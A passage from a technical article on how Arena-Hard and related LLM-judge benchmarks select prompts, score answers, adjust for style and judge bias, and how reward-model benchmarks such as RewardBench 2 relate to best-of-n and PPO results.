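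Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight small open models on both versions with the same judge, Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.5-9B won 81% of comparisons on v0.1 and 50% on v2.0, and Olmo-3-7B-Think won 53% and 15%. The researchers describe v2.0 as the hardest English benchmark for every model they tested. But v2.0 also has much stronger baseline models, so the lower win rates don't show that its prompts are harder.

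A stronger baseline model can make a benchmark worse at separating weak systems. On v0.1, the confidence intervals of the eight models do not overlap for 26 of the 28 pairs. On v2.0, this is true of at most 24 pairs, because several models win only 1% to 4% of the time and their intervals overlap. A benchmark's separability thus depends on the systems tested and the baseline model as well as the prompts.

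Both versions are still in use. JudgeArena supports each, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) reports results on both parts of v2.0.

### WildBench and multilingual versions

WildBench, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues released in 2024, also takes challenging tasks from real users and scores the answers with an LLM judge. It is separate from Wild-Hard-Auto, despite the similar name. JudgeArena covers AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and its translations, but not WildBench.

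John Dang and colleagues released the translated benchmark, m-Arena-Hard, in 2024. They used Google Translate to translate the original 500 prompts into 22 languages, according to *BenchMAX* (2025), a multilingual test suite. BenchMAX reused these translations for ten of its languages, used Google Translate for six more, and then had people review and edit all the translations.

Translation tests whether a model can answer the same requests in another language, but English-speaking arena users wrote those requests, and a user in Hanoi may ask about different things. Machine translation can also damage prompts that contain code, which is a risk for a benchmark with many coding requests. *BenchMAX* reports that Google Translate had trouble leaving function names unchanged, and its developers used GPT-4o instead for a separate set of programming tasks.

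The second version of m-Arena-Hard, from 2025, contains prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 in 23 languages, including English. *mR3* (2025) reports 500 prompts, while Lushtaku and colleagues report 498. *mR3* used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while the benchmark's original judge was GPT-4o, so published scores on these prompts may not be comparable. The judge must also understand the language. Lushtaku and colleagues compared LLM judges with human votes in many languages. In three of them, they couldn't rule out that the agreement was due to chance, and their library excludes those languages by default.

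Researchers already use the multilingual sets to study repeated sampling, the family of methods that includes best-of-n. *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) evaluated repeated sampling on m-Arena-Hard in seven languages. Ammar Khairi and colleagues introduced the benchmark's second version in a study of what multilingual models gain from extra computation when answering.

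### Objections to the selection and the validation

A language model picks out the hard prompts, and it may be biased about what makes a good test, as Arena's announcement acknowledges. The developers compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found 85.6% agreement. If that rate applies to each quality separately and the errors are independent, GPT-4-Turbo would match the majority on all seven qualities for only about a third of prompts. Many prompts near the cut-off would then be included or excluded by chance.

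The developers also repeated the selection with Llama 3 70B as the annotator. On ten models, the resulting benchmark reached 86.0% agreement with the arena, against 88.4% for Arena-Hard and under 60% for random prompts, so the benefit of selection doesn't depend on one annotator. But every annotator in these checks is a language model, and the checks don't show whether people who work in a field would call the prompts hard.

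Technical prompts dominate the first version, as expected from the cut-off of six qualities. The developers acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical domains and say they plan to refine them. The creative writing prompts in v2.0 fill one gap, but they don't cover requests for personal advice, which may need neither technical precision nor much invention.

Arena visitors also aren't typical of all users, since they come to a site for comparing models. Wild-Hard-Auto partly answers this concern, because its prompts come from people who were simply using ChatGPT, and the selection still worked. But the reference ranking in that test came from arena votes, so the test shows that ChatGPT users' prompts can predict what arena visitors prefer, without showing what the ChatGPT users themselves would have preferred. Both sets also leave out the follow-up questions that make up much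 of an ordinary conversation. The developers say they used only single-turn English prompts because multi-turn data was scarce and because of their own language skills.

The last objection is that the validation is circular, since the prompts and the reference votes come from the same site. Shared origin alone doesn't explain the agreement, because the random controls also used arena prompts and agreed with the arena much less well. The circularity is more serious for the 98.6% figure, where the reference votes also come from prompts chosen by similar criteria. The developers consider this comparison fairer because the two sets of prompts are more alike. Arena's announcement adds that Arena-Hard is meant to be an inexpensive alternative to the arena, so the arena's ranking is the right standard.

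That reply is sound if the aim is to predict the arena's ranking of ordinary models. The validation covered 20 such models and no best-of-n policies. Best-of-n selection can favour features that people and the LLM judge value differently, and a high correlation across ordinary models doesn't rule this out.

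## How an LLM judge turns answers into a benchmark score

For each of Arena-Hard's 500 hard prompts, the judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline model's answer twice, swapping their order the second time. The score summarises these 1,000 verdicts.

### From two answers to a verdict

Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of how far Arena-Hard's results depend on the judge's instructions, reprints those instructions in full. The judge sees the prompt and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares both answers with its own, corrects any mistakes it finds, and considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. It also considers creativity, where the prompt calls for it, and any missing information. The judge ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly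 better, the two are about the same, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

A judge that writes its own answer first can check the answers it is judging against it. But if the judge gets the problem wrong, it may mark a correct answer as mistaken.

The second comparison swaps the order of the answers because some LLM judges favour whichever comes first or last. A judge that always slightly preferred the first answer would give each model one slight win, and the two would cancel out.

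### Ten prompts, twenty verdicts

In this invented example, each verdict is stated from the tested model's perspective, and the last column shows the outcome after averaging the two orders.

| Prompt | Tested model's answer shown first | Tested model's answer shown second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significantly better | Slightly better | Win |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Slightly better | Slightly better | Win |
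| 5 | Slightly better | Tie | Win |
| 6 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| 7 | Slightly better | Slightly worse | Tie |
| 8 | Tie | Slightly worse | Loss |
| 9 and 10 | Significantly worse | Significantly worse | Loss |

Arena-Hard counts a "significantly better" verdict as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. The tested model has one "significantly better" verdict, nine "slightly better" verdicts and four ties, for a total of 3 + 9 + 2 = 14 wins. The baseline has four "significantly better" verdicts, two "slightly better" verdicts and the same four ties, for a total of 12 + 2 + 2 = 16. The tested model's win rate is 14/(14 + 16), or 46.7%.

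So a model that won five prompts and lost three scores below 50%, because two of the losses were big. If every win counted once, it would score 60%. Yorke's measure, which spaces the five verdicts equally from 0 to 100, gives 51.25. LMSYS gave big losses more weight because this helped to separate models. That choice is defensible, but it means the "win rate" isn't the share of prompts won.

The Bradley–Terry model then gives each model a strength. The tested model's strength relative to the baseline model is log(14/16), or −0.13, which the logistic function converts back to the weighted share of 46.7%. This basic fit only reproduces the share because every comparison involves the same baseline model, but it becomes useful once style control adds more terms.

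The interval comes from bootstrapping, as in the tests of separability. Yorke resamples whole prompts, keeping the verdicts from both orders together. In the example this gives an interval of roughly 20% to 85%, while resampling the twenty verdicts separately gives roughly 25% to 70%. The wider interval is fairer because two verdicts on the same pair of answers aren't independent. With 500 prompts, the published intervals extend about 2.5 points on either side of the score.

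The two versions of the benchmark also differ in their judges, which Lushtaku and colleagues list beside the baseline models:

| Version | Baseline model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| v0.1 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4-Turbo |
| v2.0, hard prompts | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 by default in the code; Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |
| v2.0, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same two |

A v2.0 score therefore needs the judge's name beside it.

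### Style control

Style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{tested model wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{tested}} - \beta_{\text{baseline}} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The β values are the models' strengths. The z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their density of headers, bold text and lists, and the γ values measure how much each difference influences the judge. For length, z is calculated from the difference in token counts divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

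The fit estimates all the β and γ values together from every model's comparisons. Each model has its own strength, so the γ values reflect how a model's results differ between prompts where its answer is relatively long and those where it is relatively short. The reported score leaves out the style terms, so it estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. If a model wins 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41) and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of those log-odds, its adjusted win rate is about 53%.

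*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* tests the adjustment by adding one line of instruction to Llama-3.1-70B and scoring the answers on v0.1.

| Added instruction | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain with as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
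| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the unadjusted score by nine points. With style control, the detailed answers scored about two points below the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the same reversal.

In the paper's experiment, four fixed instructions didn't raise the style-controlled scores of three models. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that nobody can game those scores through length or markdown. None of the instructions involved drawing many answers and searching for the one that scores highest.

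The markdown row also suggests that the adjustment can overcorrect. Heavy markdown hardly changed the judge's overall score before adjustment, but the adjusted score fell by seven points. The adjustment apparently subtracted the boost that the fit predicted from so much formatting, although the model hadn't received one.

Style control can't remove the effect of anything outside its four features, such as a confident tone or a false claim that sounds precise. It may also remove credit that an answer deserves. If longer answers win because they include a step the user needs, the fit still attributes the advantage to style. Style control adjusts the final score but leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged. In the room-booking example, it might reduce the credit answer C gets for its full code listing, but it wouldn't correct for C's false explanation of the bug.

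People respond to style too. When Arena applied the same kind of adjustment to human votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may give high scores to answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a simple difference in scores can combine both effects. Researchers try to separate them by comparing different judges' scores for the same answer or by controlling for answer quality.

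*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how LLM judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgments, placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the anonymous labels on Arena-Hard probably give little protection against it.

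Not all LLM judges favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. On Arena-Hard's prompts, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

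An early LMSYS experiment shows how hard it is to detect self-preference from scores alone. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the v0.1 judge, three Claude models gained 11 to 17 points, but Yi-34B and Starling-LM-7B-beta, from unrelated developers, each gained more than 20. Claude 3 Opus seldom called an answer "significantly better", so weak models had fewer losses that counted three times, and their scores moved towards 50%. This doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus's own score moved away from 50%, from 60.4 to 71.8. Self-preference might explain it, though Claude 3 Opus still ranked one version of GPT-4-Turbo above itself.

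Combining judges is one remedy for their biases. With GPT-4-Turbo as the only judge, OpenAI's models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the arena's human ranking, and Claude models ranked up to two places lower. Arena-Hard's developers then combined its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's models now ranked 0.4 places too low on average, but Claude 2.1 ranked three places too high. Agreement with the arena rose only from 90.9% to 91.5%. Combining judges offsets biases that point in different directions but, as with an ensemble of reward models, can't correct a bias that all of them share.

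On v2.0's hard prompts, the judge, GPT-4.1, and the baseline, o3-mini, are both OpenAI models, so the judge could favour the baseline. If two best-of-n systems draw from the same base policy, this bias should affect both about equally and matter less for the gap between them.

### What changes when nothing changes

Yorke tested how stable the verdicts are. She fixed the 500 hard prompts of v2.0 and two sets of answers, with GPT-4.1 mini as the tested model and o3-mini as the baseline. GPT-4.1 judged them at temperature zero under eight setups, which combined three choices:

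- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first;
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone;
- no description of the task, or a line saying that it is coding assistance.

The default setup ran three times and the other seven ran twice each, for a total of 17 runs on one day in October 2026. A prompt's outcome changes when the tested model's result on it switches between a win, a tie and a loss.

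| Setup | Score change from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Outcomes that change on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
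| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, a range of about one point, but 21.2% of outcomes changed between one run and another. A hosted model can give different output even at temperature zero. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete verdicts (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

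To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' own rerun rates. For the accuracy-first criteria, this leaves 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points. For the coding description, it leaves 3.8 points, mostly from mathematics prompts, where the description is false. On coding prompts alone, the description's effect is indistinguishable from that of a rerun.

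The label-only setup leaves 28.2 points, largely because the judge's share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdict switched from one model to the other on only 4.0% of prompts. This setup also dropped the instructions to write an answer first and to check for errors, so the result can't be attributed to the missing reasoning alone.

In an earlier test in May, Yorke replaced the judge with other models. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. These comparisons are rougher because she ran each judge once and some generation settings differed.

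### Why the average holds still

Most changes on a rerun are small, and they go both ways. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If each of those prompts moved by 25 points on the 0-to-100 scale, all in the same direction, the average over 500 prompts would shift by 5.25 points. If the directions were random, the shift would typically be about √105 × 25/500, or half a point.

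The unstable prompts are mostly close comparisons. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the two verdicts averaged to a tie, but only about 5% of the time at the two largest margins. A small part of the instability comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Counting these cases as ties lowers the overall share of outcomes that change on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

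The four-point drop in the label-only setup is a shift shared across verdicts, so averaging them can't cancel it. The interval from resampling prompts doesn't reflect the shift either, because the same judge gave every verdict under the same instructions.

Yorke concludes that a setup may be reliable enough to compare two systems overall but too unstable to label individual prompts. Preference data for a reward model depends on single verdicts, as does a list of prompts on which a new system got worse. If raising n from 16 to 64 changed the outcome on 60 prompts, the judge's instability alone could explain the changes.

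Even the average score can leave a model's rank uncertain. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three default runs, scored by Arena-Hard's own method, because several other models were within about two points of it.

The 21.2% is probably high for a typical comparison, because Yorke chose two nearly level models and many prompts were close. She cites a parallel study by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts on reruns. On v0.1, LMSYS ran the judge three times on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which loses clearly to the baseline, and got scores of 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75.

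### Reproducing a score with another judge

A benchmark's judge can also change or disappear, because providers update hosted models without notice and eventually withdraw them. JudgeArena, a library that Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, lets users run Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks with a judge they can keep. It also records the software, settings and instructions used in each run.

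By default, JudgeArena has the judge score each answer from 0 to 10 instead of choosing one of Arena-Hard's five verdicts. The library then converts the difference between the two scores into a probability using σ(0.3 × difference), so a one-point lead gives 57% and a nine-point lead gives 94%. JudgeArena's results therefore can't be compared with those on a published leaderboard. A fair comparison requires running every system again with the same judge and library version. The researchers also warn that anyone free to choose the settings can tune the judge until a favoured method looks good.

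The library also works without a single baseline model. In one test, an LLM judge replaced the human voters in 2,000 old arena comparisons among 20 models. The estimated arena ratings were off by an average of 54 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger model wins about 58% of the time. That is accurate enough to show roughly where a model ranks, but not to order models with similar ratings.

### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

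A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when asked again. It agrees with people if it picks the answers they pick. It is correct if the answer it picks really is better.

Repeatability is the easiest property to achieve and guarantees the least, because a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable. Yorke's most repeatable setup changed only 2.0% of outcomes on a rerun, but it called a tie on 52.7% of prompts.

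Agreement with people on single prompts is much lower. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Reruns of Yorke's default setup had a kappa of 0.763 with each other. In Lushtaku and colleagues' English test, LLM judges had a kappa of only 0.08 to 0.17 with human votes. The researchers reached about 0.2 when they labelled 200 prompts themselves, so part of the problem is that people disagree with each other. They write that the judges beat this figure, but their results don't show it. The two tests used different prompts and scales, so the gap between them is meaningful only because it is large. Averaging helps here as well. Most judges in the English test had rank correlations of about 0.7 with the human ranking of models, though with wide intervals.

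Checking correctness requires a test that doesn't rely on anyone's preference. One programming prompt in Yorke's set came with three worked examples, so she ran both models' programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but the default judge had recorded a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini. A later rerun reversed that verdict, so the judge was also inconsistent on this prompt.

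A judge's verdicts can also be repeatable, agree with people's votes and still be wrong. In the room-booking example, answer C blames unsorted input and leaves the bug in place, while the baseline model advises adding print statements. Suppose the judge picks C in both orders on every rerun, and nine in ten voters pick C too, because they read the code without running it. More reruns or votes would only confirm the mistake. Running C's code on a short booking inside a long one would expose the bug, but most Arena-Hard prompts have no such test, and Yorke could check the answers to only four prompts.

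## What a best-of-n comparison measures: the reward model or the policy

A best-of-n system's benchmark score depends on at least the base policy, the reward model, n and the judge. Comparing two systems shows the effect of one of these only if the other three stay the same.

| What stays the same | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, n and judge | Reward model | How well each reward model selects from this policy's answers |
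| Reward model, n and judge | Base policy | How good each policy's answers are after this selection |
| Policy, reward model and judge | n | Whether more selection helps |
| Policy, reward model and n | Judge | How much the result depends on the judge |
| Judge | Policy and reward model, perhaps also n | Which whole system the judge prefers |

The prompts and the baseline model also have to stay the same in every row.

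In the room-booking example, a reward model that preferred A would have given the user her fix. A base policy that wrote only answers like A and D would have done the same, even with the old reward model. Both changes help the user equally, but a developer who doesn't know which one was made can't tell what to keep.

### How a weaker policy can win at n = 16

Suppose each answer has a quality measured in points, and the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt is normally distributed. A steady policy averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and a varied policy averages 64 with a standard deviation of 10. An accurate reward model ranks answers by their true quality, while a noisy one adds an independent random error to each answer's quality, with a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the average quality of the selected answer.

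| n | Steady policy, accurate reward model | Varied policy, accurate reward model | Steady policy, noisy reward model | Varied policy, noisy reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| 64 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

With one answer each, the steady policy leads by six points. With the accurate reward model, the varied policy overtakes it at n = 6 and leads by almost three points at n = 16. The expected score of the best of n answers is some number of standard deviations above the policy's average. One standard deviation is 10 points for the varied policy and 5 for the steady one, so the varied policy takes the lead once that number exceeds 1.2.

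The noisy reward model delays the point where the other policy overtakes the steady one until about n = 19, so the steady policy is still just ahead at n = 16. Which policy scores higher at n = 16 therefore depends on the reward model, which is not part of either policy.

The policy and the reward model also don't contribute fixed amounts that add up. Say one team pairs the steady policy with the noisy reward model and scores 72.1, and another pairs the varied policy with the accurate reward model and scores 81.7. If the first team switched to the accurate reward model first, it would gain 6.7 points, and switching to the varied policy would then add 2.8. If it switched policies first, it would lose 0.2 points, and the accurate reward model would then add 9.8. The reward model's share of the gap therefore depends on the order of the changes, and a researcher has to run all four combinations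 to see this.

### Reward models on the same candidates

Reward-model benchmarks test the selecting model separately by measuring how often it correctly ranks answers whose order is known. This takes much less compute than running a full best-of-n evaluation for every reward model, but it's useful only if the results predict how well the model selects answers in best-of-n sampling.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These include factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the reward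 model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The top model in the paper's results averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

RewardBench 2 compared its scores with best-of-n results on seven evaluation sets, using 16 candidates per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training. Each of 113 reward models ranked the same candidates, and its best-of-16 result was the average performance of its top-ranked answers. The policy, n and the scoring of the final answers stayed the same, so differences between the results came from the reward models. Average RewardBench 2 scores and average best-of-16 results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

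This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate strong reward models from weak ones. The benchmark is less useful for choosing among strong ones. Malik and colleagues publish full figures for nine comparable reward models built on Tulu models, with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7. From these figures, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 scores is about 0.7, but it drops to about 0.35 without the weakest of them. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer shouldn't expect a lead of two or three points on the benchmark to carry over to best-of-n.

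Six of the seven evaluation sets also have answers that a program can check, and only AlpacaEval 2 is open-ended. The 0.87 is therefore mostly about finding correct answers, and may not hold for the mix of coding, advice and explanation in a hard-prompt benchmark.

The researchers also tried stronger models as the policy but dropped them because too many of their 16 candidates were correct. Selection can't help when the candidates are equally good, so the policy a developer wants to use may be a poor choice for testing reward models.

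### Selection curves and human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which measures selection directly. They drew 32 answers per prompt from each of four models on five sets of checkable tasks. For every pool size K from 1 to 32, they plotted how often a reward model's top choice was correct, alongside the curve for a perfect selector.

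They summarise each curve in three numbers. The maximum is the highest accuracy at any K, and the end score is the accuracy at K = 32. In an invented case where accuracy climbs from 50% to 68% at K = 12 and then drops to 61%, the maximum is 68% and the end score 61%, a gap that points to overoptimisation. On a set of programming tasks, many of the reward models they tested showed such a decline. The third number is an error:

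$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32} E\big[(g(\hat y_K) - \max_{y \in S_K} g(y))^2\big]$$

Here S_K is a pool of K answers, ŷ_K is the answer the reward model selects from it, and g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is 1 only if the pool contains a correct answer and the reward model selects a wrong one. The error is the average rate at which this happens, so pools in which every answer is wrong add nothing to it.

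Frick and colleagues discarded prompts whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, and in most cases also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right. This makes the test more sensitive but also makes selection look more valuable than it is in ordinary use. If only 40% of prompts remain, a gain of 20 points on them is a gain of 8 points across all prompts, or slightly more if selection also helps on a few of the discarded ones.

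The second half of their benchmark has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers by 20 models, with separate results for hard and easy prompts. Accuracy is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which a scorer agrees with the voter. Rank correlation measures how closely the scorer's ranking of the 20 models matches the voters' ranking.

| Scorer | Accuracy, hard prompts | Accuracy, easy prompts | Rank correlation, hard prompts | Rank correlation, easy prompts |
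|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.4% | 66.9% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 61.7% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Naive preference for the longer answer | 59.7% | 59.2% | 0.59 | 0.09 |

These scorers did almost as well on hard prompts as on easy ones. The Skywork model agreed with voters less often than a rule that picks the longer answer, yet it ranked the 20 models in almost the same order as people did. Random mistakes average out in a ranking of models, but best-of-n makes one choice per prompt, and the user gets that answer. A reward model that ranks models well can therefore still be bad at choosing between two answers.

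Frick and colleagues also linked their measures to human preferences among models trained using the reward models. Nine reward models each scored the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer was paired with a rejected answer from the same pool, and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three unaltered ones. The best trained model was rated 1,216 and the worst 1,172, a gap at which the better model wins about 56% of the time. The unaltered starting model was rated 1,178, and four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement over it.

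Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best. The researchers report a correlation of 77% for their evaluations overall, but the rank correlations in the table's last two columns had almost no predictive value. Maximum and end scores also did worse than accuracy. This doesn't show that those scores measure best-of-n poorly, because visitors voted on single answers from retrained models, not on the answers chosen in the best-of-16 selection that began the experiment.

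### Best-of-5 on Arena-Hard

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test to a hard-prompt evaluation. Its prompts come from real users in 49 kinds of situation, and GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers. Three human annotators compared 200 sampled pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo agreed with them on helpfulness about 75% of the time.

For each question, the reward model must either pick the better of two answers or score one good answer above every answer in a list of at least two worse ones. One error fails the whole list, so a reward model that gets 80% of pairs right would pass a list with two worse answers 64% of the time if its errors were independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a reward model, got 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs right and 70.5% of the lists.

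Zhou and colleagues then had reward models choose the best of five answers on Arena-Hard and on two other sets, one of mixed tasks and one of harmful requests. They ranked the reward models by the resulting scores, and this ranking correlated positively with the one from their own benchmark. The benchmark's lists generally predicted best-of-5 results better than its pairs did. Rankings from the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated poorly with the best-of-5 rankings.

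The evidence is weaker than the description suggests. The correlations in the summary chart appear to stay below about 0.6, and the test covered only models that output a score. The leaderboard has eight of these, and with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-4-Turbo both produced the benchmark's labels and was Arena-Hard's original judge, so some of the agreement may come from its own preferences.

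### Perfect ranking is enough for best-of-n

All three benchmarks score a reward model on how correctly it ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that orders every pair correctly, is always optimal for best-of-n. It picks the best candidate from any pool the policy produces.

The result doesn't extend to imperfect reward models, because pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while best-of-n is affected only by mistakes about which answer ranks first. For example, ten candidates form 45 pairs. A reward model that orders nine candidates correctly but ranks the worst one first gets 36 pairs right (80%), yet best-of-n returns the worst answer. A reward model that ranks the best candidate first but reverses the other nine gets only 9 pairs right (20%), yet best-of-n returns the best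 answer. Real reward models make less regular mistakes, but the example shows why a list with one good answer can be a better test than a set of pairs.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model isn't always enough for reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the policy according to how much better or worse an answer scores than the policy's other likely answers. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, the policy gets very little signal, even if the ranking is correct. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles it.

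One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. A modified version of the gold reward ranked all answers in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together, so it was 100% accurate but had a reward variance of 0.111. One of the ordinary proxy reward models ordered only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Over six passes through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, one proxy worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall.

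RewardBench 2 reports a related reversal. Malik and colleagues used some of their reward models both to select best-of-16 responses and to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two right-hand columns average different sets of tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
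|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, different training | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Of the reward models in this table, the one that did best at best-of-n selection barely improved that score when used for PPO, while the one that did worst raised it by about six points. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to lineage, since PPO worked well only when the reward model and the policy had developed from the same post-trained model. A developer may therefore choose badly by picking a reward model for training based on its best-of-n results, or for best-of-n based on its training results.

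### Why a high correlation makes a poor target

The value of a reward-model benchmark lies in predicting later results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) warns that adjusting a benchmark to predict them as well as possible can do harm, because the results vary with the optimisation method. A benchmark adjusted to match best-of-n results would mispredict PPO results in cases like the one in the table above.

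They propose aiming at the degree of overoptimisation instead. For each reward model, they plot its own score and the true reward as best-of-n selection gets stronger, measure the area between the two curves, and divide it by the area under the true-reward curve. A value near zero means that the reward model's score rises and falls with the true reward. Measuring this took over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they looked for a test that needed less compute and would predict it.

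They compared 16 designs on mathematics problems with 14 reward models. The results below are for one of their two policies, with correctness as the true reward. An r² of 1 would mean the test predicts the degree of overoptimisation perfectly.

| Correct answers from | Wrong answers from | r² |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, rewriting the human solutions | One other model | 0.50 to 0.68 |
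| GPT-4o, rewriting the human solutions | One answer from a random model | 0.82 |
| Three random models | Three random models | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics, and that design predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by distinguishing human answers from machine-written ones. The best design required each correct answer to outscore all three wrong ones.

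Kim and colleagues then found that their own target had the same problem. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for the degree of overoptimisation but only 0.74 for results after PPO, where another design exceeded 0.83. They conclude that the degree of overoptimisation is useful to monitor but a bad end goal. All of these results come from mathematics, where correctness settles which answer is better. Open-ended prompts have no such standard, so a designer who tunes a benchmark for correlation also tunes it to the judge that produced the scores.

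### When the policies change

A test of policies keeps the reward model and n fixed, but that reward model may suit one policy better than another. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models trained from each base model ranked answers from that model or its family somewhat higher than other reward models did.

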